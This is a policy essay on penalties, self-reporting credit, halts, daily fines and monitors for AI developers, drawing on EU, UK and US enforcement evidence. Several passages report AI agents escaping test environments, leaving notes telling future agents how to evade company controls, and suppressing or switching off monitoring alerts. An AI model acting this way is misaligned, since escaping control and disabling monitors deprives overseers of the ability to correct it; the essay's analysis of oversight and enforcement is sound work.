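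Reporting is less attractive if a developer can stay silent and still earn credit by cooperating once caught. If late cooperation halves the penalty, silence costs only $50 million on average, so R must be below that. A report can also lead to claims by victims and other authorities. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* describes a letter in which state officials told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. A reduction from one state is worth much less if 14 others can use the same report to seek full penalties.

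### Existing schedules of credit

The US sentencing guidelines for organizations, in force since 1991, convert credit into points. The judge starts with a base fine, which is often the firm's gain, and a culpability score of 5. The score rises by up to 5 points if senior people at a large firm took part in the crime or ignored it, and by 3 if the firm obstructed the investigation. An effective compliance program lowers it by 3 points. The final score sets a minimum and maximum multiplier for the base fine.

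The table applies this method to a firm with more than 5,000 employees that gained $100 million from a crime an executive knew about. It is only an illustration for AI, since breaching the safety duties is not a crime.

| Credit | Score | Multiplier | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 to 4 | $200 million to $400 million |
| Admission | 9 | 1.8 to 3.6 | $180 million to $360 million |
| Admission and cooperation | 8 | 1.6 to 3.2 | $160 million to $320 million |
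| Admission, cooperation and prompt self-report | 5 | 1 to 2 | $100 million to $200 million |
| All of these and an effective program | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $40 million to $80 million |

The judge also adds any gain the firm still holds, but a separate statute may limit the fine to twice the gain or loss. Because an executive was involved, the firm reaches the last row only if it meets extra conditions, including that its own program detected the crime before outsiders did. Arlen's theory suggests rewarding this behaviour. But the US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of almost 5,000 organizations sentenced since 1992 had received the reduction for a compliance program. This may be because prosecutors charged few firms that had good programs.

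Prosecutors settle many large cases before sentencing. In March 2026 the US Justice Department adopted a single policy for nearly all corporate crime outside antitrust. If a firm reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, prosecutors will normally decline to charge it, but the firm must give up its gain from the crime. A firm that reports but narrowly misses these conditions can receive up to 75 percent off the lowest fine in the guideline range. Other firms that cooperate can receive up to 50 percent off.

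Even these terms may not be enough to persuade a firm to report. If prosecutors declined to charge the firm in the table, it would pay back $100 million. If it stayed silent, was caught and then cooperated, it could pay as little as $80 million (half of $160 million) plus its $100 million gain, or $180 million in total. With a 25 percent chance of being caught, that averages $45 million. Reporting is financially cheaper only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 56 percent. However, avoiding a criminal charge may matter more to the firm than the money it would save by staying silent.

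Under a deferred prosecution agreement, which typically lasts about three years, a firm pays a penalty and carries out reforms. If it keeps its promises, prosecutors drop the charge. The threat to revive the charge if it doesn't has to be credible. Boeing signed an agreement in 2021 over misleading statements to regulators about the 737 Max, after two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to create an adequate compliance program. A year later the department settled with Boeing again, without a conviction.

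In England and Wales, a judge must approve each deferred prosecution agreement. The law allows these agreements only for listed economic crimes, so Parliament would have to add any new AI offence to the list. Pleading guilty at the first opportunity reduces the penalty by one third, and the reduction falls to one tenth by the first day of trial, but judges have often approved agreements that halve the penalty. Rolls-Royce received that discount in 2017 for extraordinary cooperation, although the Serious Fraud Office had approached it first. If other firms expect the same treatment, they have much less reason to come forward early. The office said in 2025 that firms that report promptly and cooperate fully can expect to be invited to negotiate an agreement, except in unusual cases.

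EU cartel leniency has a much larger gap between the rewards for early and late cooperation. The first member to expose a secret cartel pays no fine. The next to provide valuable evidence receives a reduction of 30 to 50 percent, the one after that 20 to 30 percent, and any others up to 20 percent. Each member therefore has to worry that another will report first. An AI developer that skips an evaluation has no partner who might report it, so its main worry is that an employee, a contractor or a victim will.

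### What the AI laws offer

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the Code of Practice when setting a fine, but doesn't specify whether they should lower or raise it. Keeping a commitment is some evidence of care, while announcing one and then ignoring it makes the breach look worse. Credit merely for signing a code would reward developers whether or not they kept their commitments. Under Article 93, a developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. This resembles a deferred prosecution agreement, except that the developer pays no penalty.

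Unlike Article 99, Article 101 lists neither self-reporting nor cooperation as a factor. The Commission could probably consider them anyway as part of proportionality. But a developer deciding whether to report needs to know roughly how much reporting would reduce its fine.

Texas has more explicit rules in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act prohibits certain intentional abuses, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm, but imposes no safety duties like California's. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the firm and give it 60 days to cure the violation. A firm that fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its policies avoids a penalty. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one.

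The Texas Act also has a safe harbour that protects a defendant from liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. The safe harbour also covers violations discovered through internal review, if the defendant substantially follows the generative AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology or another recognised framework.

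The clause protects firms that test their own systems, which directly addresses Arlen's problem, but it does not expressly require them to report or correct what they find. The cure period is harder to defend for serious breaches. A developer could skip an evaluation, run it only after receiving the attorney general's notice, and keep its $100 million, no matter how large the nominal penalty. Cure periods make more sense for missing documents and clerical mistakes.

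California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain neither a cure period nor a schedule of credit. The attorneys general can still choose to be lenient with a firm that comes forward, but the firm can't rely on that leniency.

### Whether a required report can be used against its author

Regulators can encourage voluntary self-reporting with a lower penalty, or they can require reporting and add a penalty for silence. Suppose that filing a report would certainly expose a developer to the full $400 million, and that silence carries a 25 percent chance of discovery. The extra penalty for silence would have to exceed $1.2 billion to make reporting cheaper. SB 53 caps the penalty for an unreported incident at $1 million, so a developer with a serious breach to hide has little financial reason to file. Many incidents happen without any breach, though, and reporting those costs far less.

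SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but doesn't prevent the attorney general from using them to seek a penalty. Arlen and Kraakman point out that American companies can't invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination to withhold their records. In EU competition cases, the Commission can demand facts and documents but can't compel a firm to admit an infringement, and courts would probably apply the same limit under the AI Act.

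In Germany, authorities can use a firm's mandatory notification of a personal data breach in a fining case against that firm only if it consents. An AI law could adopt this rule for incident reports and still let regulators prove a violation with other evidence. The protection shouldn't cover false reports.

Honest reports can also contain mistakes. In *New York's RAISE Act*, a critique of the version signed in December 2025, Eden objects that developers must report within 72 hours, often before they understand what happened. He found no apparent protection for a developer who sends a preliminary report in good faith and later corrects it. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith probably reduces the risk of being penalized for an honest mistake. A legislator could remove that risk by letting developers correct their reports without penalty for, say, 30 days.

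### Whether credit works

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered credit to firms that report their own violations. If a firm finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, the agency can waive all of the part of the penalty that reflects the violation's seriousness. If the firm found the violation by chance, the agency can waive 75 percent of that part. It can still collect whatever the firm gained from the violation, so the policy comes close to the theoretical ideal.

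Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that firms reported under this policy with violations the agency found on its own. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and many concerned paperwork. Firms may have had few serious violations to report, or they may have reported violations only when the consequences were small.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared facilities that had reported violations with similar facilities that hadn't. The reporting facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance, even though regulators later scrutinised them less. Managers who had already decided to improve may have been more willing to report, so the policy may not have caused all of the improvement. Toffel and Short's earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found more self-reporting among facilities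 under close regulatory surveillance. That fits the formula, in which a higher chance of discovery makes reporting more attractive. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, likewise argue that governments must detect misconduct reliably for corporate liability to deter it.

The evidence on cartels is more encouraging but less direct. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, counted the cartels that US authorities discovered between 1985 and 2005. Discoveries jumped after the Justice Department made immunity more generous and predictable in 1993, then fell below their earlier level. This pattern is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones. Miller estimated that detection rose by about 60 percent and that cartel formation fell by a similar proportion. Both estimates depend on his model because undiscovered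 cartels can't be counted.

Brenner's *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009) examined 61 cartels and found that investigations were about a year and a half shorter after the EU introduced leniency in 1996, but found no clear sign that the program deterred cartels. The early EU program gave firms less certainty about their reward than the American one, which may explain part of the difference in results.

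### Telling a working program from a cosmetic one

Credit for a compliance program can encourage firms to set one up for show. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, argues that a company may invest just enough in compliance to shift blame onto its employees, then take less care because it feels protected. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that facilities that had promised to audit themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely. A promise to self-audit is therefore weak evidence that a firm will do so when regulators aren't checking.

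US prosecutors ask whether a compliance program is well designed, whether it has enough money and authority, and whether it works in practice. At an AI developer, they could check whether the safety team had ever delayed a release, whether managers who ignored its warnings lost any pay, and how the company found the breach. A regulator could also arrange an unannounced drill, in which a harmless agent tries to leave its test environment, and see how long the developer takes to notice. A drill would be much harder to prepare for than a document review.

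A developer whose compliance program missed the breach shouldn't receive full credit for the program, but it should still be eligible for some. Even good monitoring will miss some breaches, and firms would have less reason to pay for it if one failure ruled out all credit.

### What cooperation credit would measure at OpenAI

The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of withholding details of its losses of control, though the company itself reported that there were more than 80. If a regulator gave credit for the number of incidents disclosed, OpenAI might receive a lot of it, even if it had left out the worst incidents or given no useful details.

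OpenAI describes a more cooperative approach. In August it said it was reviewing the attack with external advisers and would share a technical report with the relevant authorities (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). On the day California sued, it announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, 2026). These steps, together with the safeguards and reports OpenAI cites in its defence, could earn it credit for fixing the problem, but they don't establish whether the attorney general received everything he needed.

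To judge whether a developer's disclosure is complete, a regulator would need a list of all incidents that meet an agreed definition, signed by a responsible executive. It would also need an outside expert to compare the list with a sample of the raw logs. The developer would have to preserve the evidence. The Next Web reports that the states want OpenAI to keep notes in which its agent told future agents how to escape the company's controls. A developer may have legitimate reasons to redact some records, such as protecting legal advice or hiding unrepaired weaknesses in other companies' systems. Confidential inspection could still allow much of the redacted material to be checked.

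Credit should also depend on who found the incident and whether the law already required the firm to hand over the information. Hugging Face alerted OpenAI to the July attack, so OpenAI could hardly claim full credit for finding it. A firm could have a stronger claim for incidents that no outsider had noticed, as Anthropic could for the two break-ins its victims had missed. A firm shouldn't receive a discount merely for obeying a subpoena.

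A regulator could discourage selective disclosure by withdrawing all credit if it later discovered an incident the developer had hidden. Suppose a developer has earned a $300 million reduction on a $400 million penalty. With a one in four chance of discovery, hiding one more incident would cost it $75 million on average, in addition to any penalty for the incident itself.

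## Adding orders that change what the developer does

A developer can pay a penalty and go on running the same unsafe tests, and one that can easily afford the fine may choose to do so. If the breach continues and the fine takes two years to arrive, the danger lasts for those two years. Money also can't reverse some harms. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, for example, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

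The legal economist Robert Cooter argued in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that officials should charge a price for conduct when they can measure the harm but don't know which conduct is best, and should prohibit conduct when they know what is right but can't measure the harm. AI safety often fits the second description. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from an unmonitored test of dangerous agents, but it is fairly obvious that the developer should monitor them.

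### Stopping a model or a test

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a provider reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. Oddly, the Commission must evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern before it can ask for measures against a systemic risk, but it can ask for the model's withdrawal without an evaluation whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". The principle of proportionality would probably rule out withdrawal where a smaller fix would do. The article sets no timetable, and talks with the provider beforehand are optional.

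A spokesman for the European Commission said in September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) thinks a recall is unlikely but points out that even a restriction could make particular versions or features unavailable in the EU.

The Commission can act faster through interim measures, such as the ban based on a prima facie finding described earlier. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows these measures before a case opens if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It sets no limit on how long the ban can last.

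The penalty for ignoring the ban is also unclear. Disobeying an interim measure is not a ground for a fine under Article 101 unless the Commission can treat the interim measure as a measure under Article 93. A provider might also argue that a procedural regulation can't create a power to ban a product. The Commission could reply that in *Camera Care* (1980) the European Court of Justice accepted an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases.

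Withdrawal and interim bans are a poor fit for the summer's incidents. Even if the Act covers models that escape during testing, taking a model off the market doesn't stop its developer from testing it.

British workplace safety inspectors have a power that would fit better. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector who believes that an activity risks serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, which can take effect immediately. The inspector doesn't need a court's approval, and the firm need not have broken the law. For less urgent breaches, an improvement notice gives the firm at least 21 days to fix the problem. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force during an appeal. Ignoring either notice is a crime. An AI inspector with the same power could stop a single test, which would cost the developer far less than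 losing a product.

Inspectors can be wrong. In 2013 an inspector prohibited access to a helideck on a Chevron oil platform because the stairways looked dangerously corroded, but laboratory tests later found the metal strong enough. The UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that a tribunal could rely on such later evidence to cancel a prohibition notice. An AI law would need an equally quick way to correct mistakes.

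The US government has already shown that it can halt a model within a day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic disabled both for every customer late that day. The Commerce Department used export control powers, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of those powers in this way.

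The letter did not give details of the danger. Anthropic understood that it concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Two weeks later the government let trusted cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). On 1 July, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reported that both models were clear to return.

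Without those details, it is hard to judge whether the halt made anyone safer. The halt did take tools away from customers who had done nothing wrong, including some who used them for defence. A better order would state the danger and what the developer must do to end the halt, and would exempt essential users from the start.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 Max met most of those conditions, and it worked. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in March 2019 after the second of two crashes and kept it out of service for 20 months. Boeing had to redesign the software that had pushed the planes' noses down, and the FAA tested the new version in flight before it lifted the order. That fault has not caused a crash since. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, roughly 80 times the $244 million criminal penalty it later agreed to pay. But the order came more than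 four months after the first crash, and it did not fix Boeing's wider quality problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 Max in flight.

### What a 30-day halt costs

A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue earns about $110 million a day, so stopping all sales for 30 days would cost it about $3.3 billion in revenue. The maximum fine under Article 101 would be $1.2 billion. However, the Commission can order a model off the European market only, and the developer may have other models to sell. The table assumes that a quarter of the developer's revenue comes from the EU.

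| What stops for 30 days | Lost revenue |
|---|---|
| All sales worldwide | $3.3 billion |
| All sales in the EU | $820 million |
| One model that earns half of EU sales | $410 million |

The loss of profit would be smaller if the developer could stop paying for the computers that run the model, but long-term computing contracts often prevent that. It would be larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed.

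A worldwide halt that costs society $3.3 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than about 0.33 percentage points. The halt costs society less than it costs the developer where customers can easily switch to another model, but it could cost society much more where a hospital or a power company can't switch.

A halt is a poor way to punish, because its length depends on how long the repair takes. An honest mistake that takes three months to fix would cost the developer far more than a deliberate lie that it can correct in a day. Regulators should therefore use a halt to remove danger and set the fine separately.

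### Penalties that grow each day

A periodic penalty payment grows each day a firm fails to do what a regulator has ordered. It can be much smaller than an ordinary fine and still work, because the regulator already knows about the breach and the penalty doesn't have to make up for a low chance of detection. In the example of the skipped evaluation, the developer gained $100 million from a 30-day head start, or about $3.3 million a day. A daily penalty slightly above that would remove the developer's reason to delay complying.

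The Commission probably can't impose periodic penalty payments on the providers of AI models. The first paragraph of Article 101 grants a power to impose fines, and the article mentions periodic penalty payments only in the sentence about fixing the amount. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 mentions them only in its rules on time limits. The Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, calls for enforcement "inter alia, by means of fines", which leaves room for other sanctions but doesn't create any. In *Könecke* (1984), the European Court of Justice held that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

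The 2026 amendment further weakens the Commission's position. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gave the AI Office an express power to impose daily penalties over AI systems under its direct supervision, but did not change Article 101. The AI Office could therefore charge OpenAI for each day it withheld information about ChatGPT, but apparently not for each day it withheld information about its underlying model.

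The EU's Digital Services Act has no such gap. Its clause on the largest platforms, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission use daily penalties to obtain information, carry out an inspection, or enforce interim measures, binding commitments and final decisions. The Commission can reduce the total once the platform obeys. The clause words the limit on each day's penalty clumsily, but Ireland's law for its own regulator, in the Irish Statute Book's *Digital Services Act 2024* (2024), states it plainly as 5 percent of average daily turnover.

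For the developer with $40 billion in revenue, that limit would be about $5.5 million a day. That is more than it gained by skipping the evaluation, and after 219 days the total would exceed the maximum fine under Article 101. For a developer with $600 million in revenue, the limit would be about $82,000 a day, so a stopping order would be much more effective.

Even a penalty of $5.5 million a day might not make a developer withdraw its models. The larger developer's EU sales are about $27 million a day, so it would make more money by continuing to sell and paying the penalty if its profit margin there were above 20 percent. The maximum fine for refusing to withdraw its models equals only 44 days of those sales. The Commission could fine the developer again if it kept refusing, but each decision takes time. Legislators should add daily penalties to Article 101 and set the maximum penalty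 for defying a withdrawal order at no less than the revenue from the continued sales.

The penalties for violating American court orders can be small too. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, but the state's Unfair Competition Law sets a civil penalty of at most $6,000 a day for intentionally violating such an order. A judge can also punish disobedience as contempt of court, which OpenAI's executives would probably take more seriously than the civil penalty.

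### Monitors, probation and remedial orders

Some failures need supervision over months or years. An outside expert, called a monitor, can check whether a firm is carrying out promised reforms and report back to a court or regulator. In the United States, a judge can put a convicted company on probation for up to five years and appoint a monitor as a condition. Breaches of the AI safety duties are not crimes, so a monitor for an AI developer would have to come from a civil court order or a settlement. Appointing one can take months. The firm pays the fees, which can reach tens of millions of dollars, though delays to its products may cost it more.

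British courts can make a remedial order, which tells a convicted company to correct the failings behind its offence. It often comes too late to matter, because the company has usually had years to correct the failings before sentencing.

Probation failed badly at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility. A jury convicted the company of safety offences after one of its gas pipelines exploded and killed eight people. In 2017 a court imposed a $3 million fine and five years' probation under a monitor. During those five years PG&E's equipment started at least 31 wildfires, which killed 113 people, according to William Alsup, the judge who supervised the probation. He concluded that probation had failed to rehabilitate the company.

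PG&E's probation arose from its gas pipelines, but its power lines caused most of the later deaths. An order that dealt only with escapes from test environments could similarly miss the next danger at an AI developer. Judge Alsup also struggled to choose a technical remedy. In 2019 he proposed that PG&E inspect its whole grid and remove every tree that could fall on a line. PG&E replied that this could cost up to $150 billion, and he settled for requiring it to follow state law and its own safety plan.

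Judges would find it harder to write such orders for AI developers. An order to "monitor your agents" is less clear than it sounds, because Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI had found that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A court could avoid choosing the technical method by ordering a result, for example that outside testers fail to get an agent past the monitoring in a set number of attempts. The court would still need an expert to judge whether the attempts were serious.

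That expert is hard to find because developers employ or pay many of the people who understand their models. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 requires the Commission, before it appoints an expert to evaluate a model, to consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with the provider or its rivals over at least the past 12 months. A court could check potential monitors for the same ties. It should also choose the monitor itself, since a monitor who hopes for work from other developers has a reason to be lenient.

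### Deleting a model

The Federal Trade Commission has obtained orders requiring firms to destroy models built with data they should not have used. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed to delete facial recognition models developed from its users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to delete any algorithms built with data it had unlawfully collected from children, and paid $1.5 million. Both orders came from settlements and involved models far smaller than a frontier developer's.

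Deletion takes away what the firm gained from the unlawful data, but a model that skipped a safety test may be lawful and even safe. Destroying a model that cost $1 billion to train and earns $10 billion a year would cost the developer about $6 billion if a replacement took six months. An order to lock the model away until it passes the missing test would remove the same danger for much less. Deletion makes more sense for a model that nobody can make safe, but it wouldn't remove stolen or published copies. Investigators would also need to preserve the evidence first.

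### Publicity orders and fines paid in shares

In England and Wales, a judge sentencing a company for corporate manslaughter can order it to publicise its conviction, the facts of the offence and the fine. Printing the notice costs almost nothing, so its effect depends on who reads it and whether they can switch to another supplier. For an AI developer, a notice sent to every business customer would probably matter more than a newspaper advertisement. A court could also order the developer to publish a list of incidents, leaving out any weaknesses that have not been fixed.

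John Coffee, an American law professor, proposed a different way to make a penalty felt in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981). A convicted company would issue new shares and give them to a state fund for victims of crime. The company would keep its cash, so a large penalty need not lead to layoffs or cuts in safety spending. The existing shareholders would bear the cost, as would managers who hold shares or options. If a company has N shares and is worth V, the number of new shares needed to pay a fine of F is:

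N × F / (V − F)

A laboratory worth €30 billion with a billion shares would pay a €900 million fine by issuing about 31 million new shares, or 3 percent of the new total. A law could instead set the penalty as a percentage of the shares, so that nobody would have to agree on what a private company is worth.

None of the three AI laws provides for a fine paid in shares. The greatest danger is that a government holding shares in a developer would profit from regulating it lightly. The fund receiving the shares could sell them quickly, but shares in a privately held developer may have few buyers, and a forced sale would raise less than the intended fine. Non-voting shares would keep the government out of the developer's decisions, but the government would still gain whenever the developer's value rose.

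## Checking the design against evidence on what deters companies

The design choices so far rest mostly on economic theory, legal texts and individual cases. Researchers have tested parts of the theory on real companies, especially in workplace safety, where inspectors visit thousands of sites and employers have to record injuries. Much less research covers companies as large as the leading AI developers.

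### Inspections with and without penalties

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen this way with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. Inspections reduced the injury rate by 9.4 percent (plausible range 2 to 18 percent) and the cost of injuries by 26 percent, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. According to Harvard's summary for managers (2012), these were single-plant firms, and the study measured the effect of inspections, not of fines.

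The same researchers later studied a federal program that used a lottery to decide which of the most hazardous workplaces outside construction to inspect. Their sample covered 13,251 workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the work, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over four years, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. It may also understate the effect, because within three years inspectors visited about a quarter of the workplaces the lottery had not selected. In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that each inspection led to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years. They also found that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better.

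Neither experiment separates the effect of the fine from the effect of the visit. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) searched almost 12,000 publications and kept 43 studies. It found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties do not, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*. An earlier review by the institute found only limited to mixed evidence that the threat of inspections and penalties alone has any effect.

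*Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries* (2013), a Cochrane review, reached much more cautious conclusions. Its reviewers considered the effect of fines uncertain, rated the evidence as low to very low in quality, and found no usable studies of prosecution. One reason for caution is that inspectors fine workplaces where they find violations. Those workplaces have more to fix than the ones that pass, so their injuries might fall further even if the fines did nothing.

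*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review, estimated that the risk of injury was 25 percent lower at inspected workplaces, but results varied so widely between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular program. In some studies, high penalties made enforcement more effective and low ones did not. Inspections that ended in an order to fix something were also more effective than those that didn't, which supports combining fines with orders.

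"High" is relative in these studies, because the maximum US federal penalty for a serious workplace safety violation was $7,000 from the early 1990s until 2016. The studies can support the idea that a real penalty works better than a warning, but they include no fines close to $400 million.

### Whether large employers respond

Penalties seem to have less effect at larger workplaces. In *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) studied inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) at single-site manufacturers in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19 to 24 percent a year for two years, but the study found no such effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees. Large employers may have ignored fines that were trivial to them, or they may already have fixed the hazards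 that inspectors usually find. The study can't separate these explanations, which have opposite implications for AI.

Schubert and colleagues describe a study with contrary results, in which repeat violations after inspections became less common at companies with 250 or more employees and more common at those with up to 20. The results also change over time. In *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, Gray and Mendeloff (2005) found that an inspection with a penalty cut injuries by about 19 percent in the early 1980s, 11 percent around 1990 and a statistically insignificant 1 percent by the mid-1990s. They could not fully explain the decline.

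A company with several sites can also limit its improvements to the places where regulators are watching. Raghunandan (2024), in *The impact of information frictions within regulators*, found that firms caught violating safety law in one US state then committed fewer violations there but more in other states. Penalties for these later violations were lower, probably because officials lacked the records to justify heavier ones. New York and the EU could likewise set penalties too low if they did not know what California had already proved against a developer.

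Britain offers the closest test of much larger fines on large companies. After the 2016 sentencing guideline, the median fine on them rose almost fifteenfold, but there seems to be no study that isolates the effect on safety. National figures show no clear improvement, with accidents at work killing between roughly 135 and 150 people in each of the four years to March 2019. Over part of that period, convictions in the Health and Safety Executive's cases fell from about 550 a year to about 360. Because companies faced heavier fines but a smaller chance of paying one, the flat figures do not prove that heavier fines fail, though they make it hard to argue that heavier fines improved safety dramatically.

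### What publicity adds

In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Workplaces just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure how a press release affected other workplaces nearby. Those in the same sector within five kilometres later committed 73 percent fewer violations. He calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson's 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the method, but the effect is large in both versions.

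*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that publicizing safety violations improved workplace safety only where unions were strong. Employers seem to have feared demands from their own workers more than embarrassment. AI developers rarely have strong unions, but they compete for a small number of researchers who can easily move to a rival. Publicity about a safety breach might deter developers if those researchers care enough to leave. It would probably have less effect than it did on a local factory, because the press already covers the leading developers closely.

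A penalty can also change what other firms expect from a regulator. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005) that a fine on one American pulp or paper mill reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. All the leading AI developers would hear of the first fine under Article 101 within hours, so it could deter more than its size suggests. A token fine would lead them to expect weak enforcement.

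### When a fine becomes a price

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied the effect of a small fine at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks (*A Fine Is a Price*, 2000). After four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels (less than $3) for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres eventually settled at about twice its earlier level. It stayed there after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, while lateness at the other four centres hardly changed.

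One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping teachers waiting, and stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for it. Another is that parents learned from the fine the worst that could happen if they were late. Before it was introduced, they might have worried that the centre would expel their child. The fine was 10 shekels, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 an hour.

The experiment carries over badly to companies in one respect, because a company doesn't feel guilt and its managers already weigh costs against revenue. But the managers are people, and a safety engineer who objects that skipping a test is illegal has a stronger argument than one who can only point to a $1 million charge. The second explanation applies to companies more directly. A developer unsure how severely California would respond to a broken promise learned from SB 53 that the penalty is at most $1 million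 per violation. That is 1 percent of the $100 million gain in the earlier example, which makes it much smaller relative to the benefit than the fine in Haifa.

The experiment suggests that a legislature shouldn't start with a low penalty and plan to raise it later, because once people see conduct as something they can pay for, it may be hard to stop. It does not show that fines in general backfire, since a fine of 200 shekels would surely have brought most parents in on time.

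### Share prices and lost reputation

If investors thought a fine would seriously damage a company, its share price should fall when they learn of it. The table shows how share prices moved on the day of several announcements.

| Date | News | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2019 | Reports that the FTC had approved Facebook's $5 billion settlement | Up about 2% |
| 22 May 2023 | Meta's €1.2 billion data protection fine | Up about 1% |
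| 5 September 2025 | Google's €2.95 billion antitrust fine | Up about 1% |
| 3 September 2025 | First trading after a US judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser | Up about 9% |

The rises don't mean that investors welcomed the fines. Facebook had warned in April 2019 that it might pay up to $5 billion, so investors had already allowed for the cost by July, and the settlement removed the risk of a worse outcome. Meta's fine equalled about 0.2 percent of the company's market value, too little for its effect to be distinguished from ordinary daily price changes. In the last row, investors valued Google's escape from a forced sale at more than $200 billion, dozens of times the fine it received two days later. This suggests that orders that change a business can frighten shareholders far more than fines do.

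Averages across many cases show a slightly different pattern. In *The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms* (2023), Adrian Ford and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 1 percent in the days after a fine, often a much larger loss than the fine. In *The Effect of EU Antitrust Investigations and Fines on a Firm's Valuation* (2013), Luca Aguzzoni, Gregor Langus and Massimo Motta found that a surprise inspection alone cut a firm's share price by nearly 3 percent. They found that the fine accounted for less than a tenth of the total loss, and attributed much of the rest to the profits that firms would lose by ending the illegal conduct.

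Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor, has spent decades measuring when lost reputation costs companies more than the penalty. With Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, he studied 585 companies that US regulators accused of misstating their accounts (*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, 2008). Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million. The reputational loss, meaning the fall in company value not explained by the penalties or the correction of the accounts, was more than seven times as large. Investors and lenders no longer trusted these companies and charged them more for financing.

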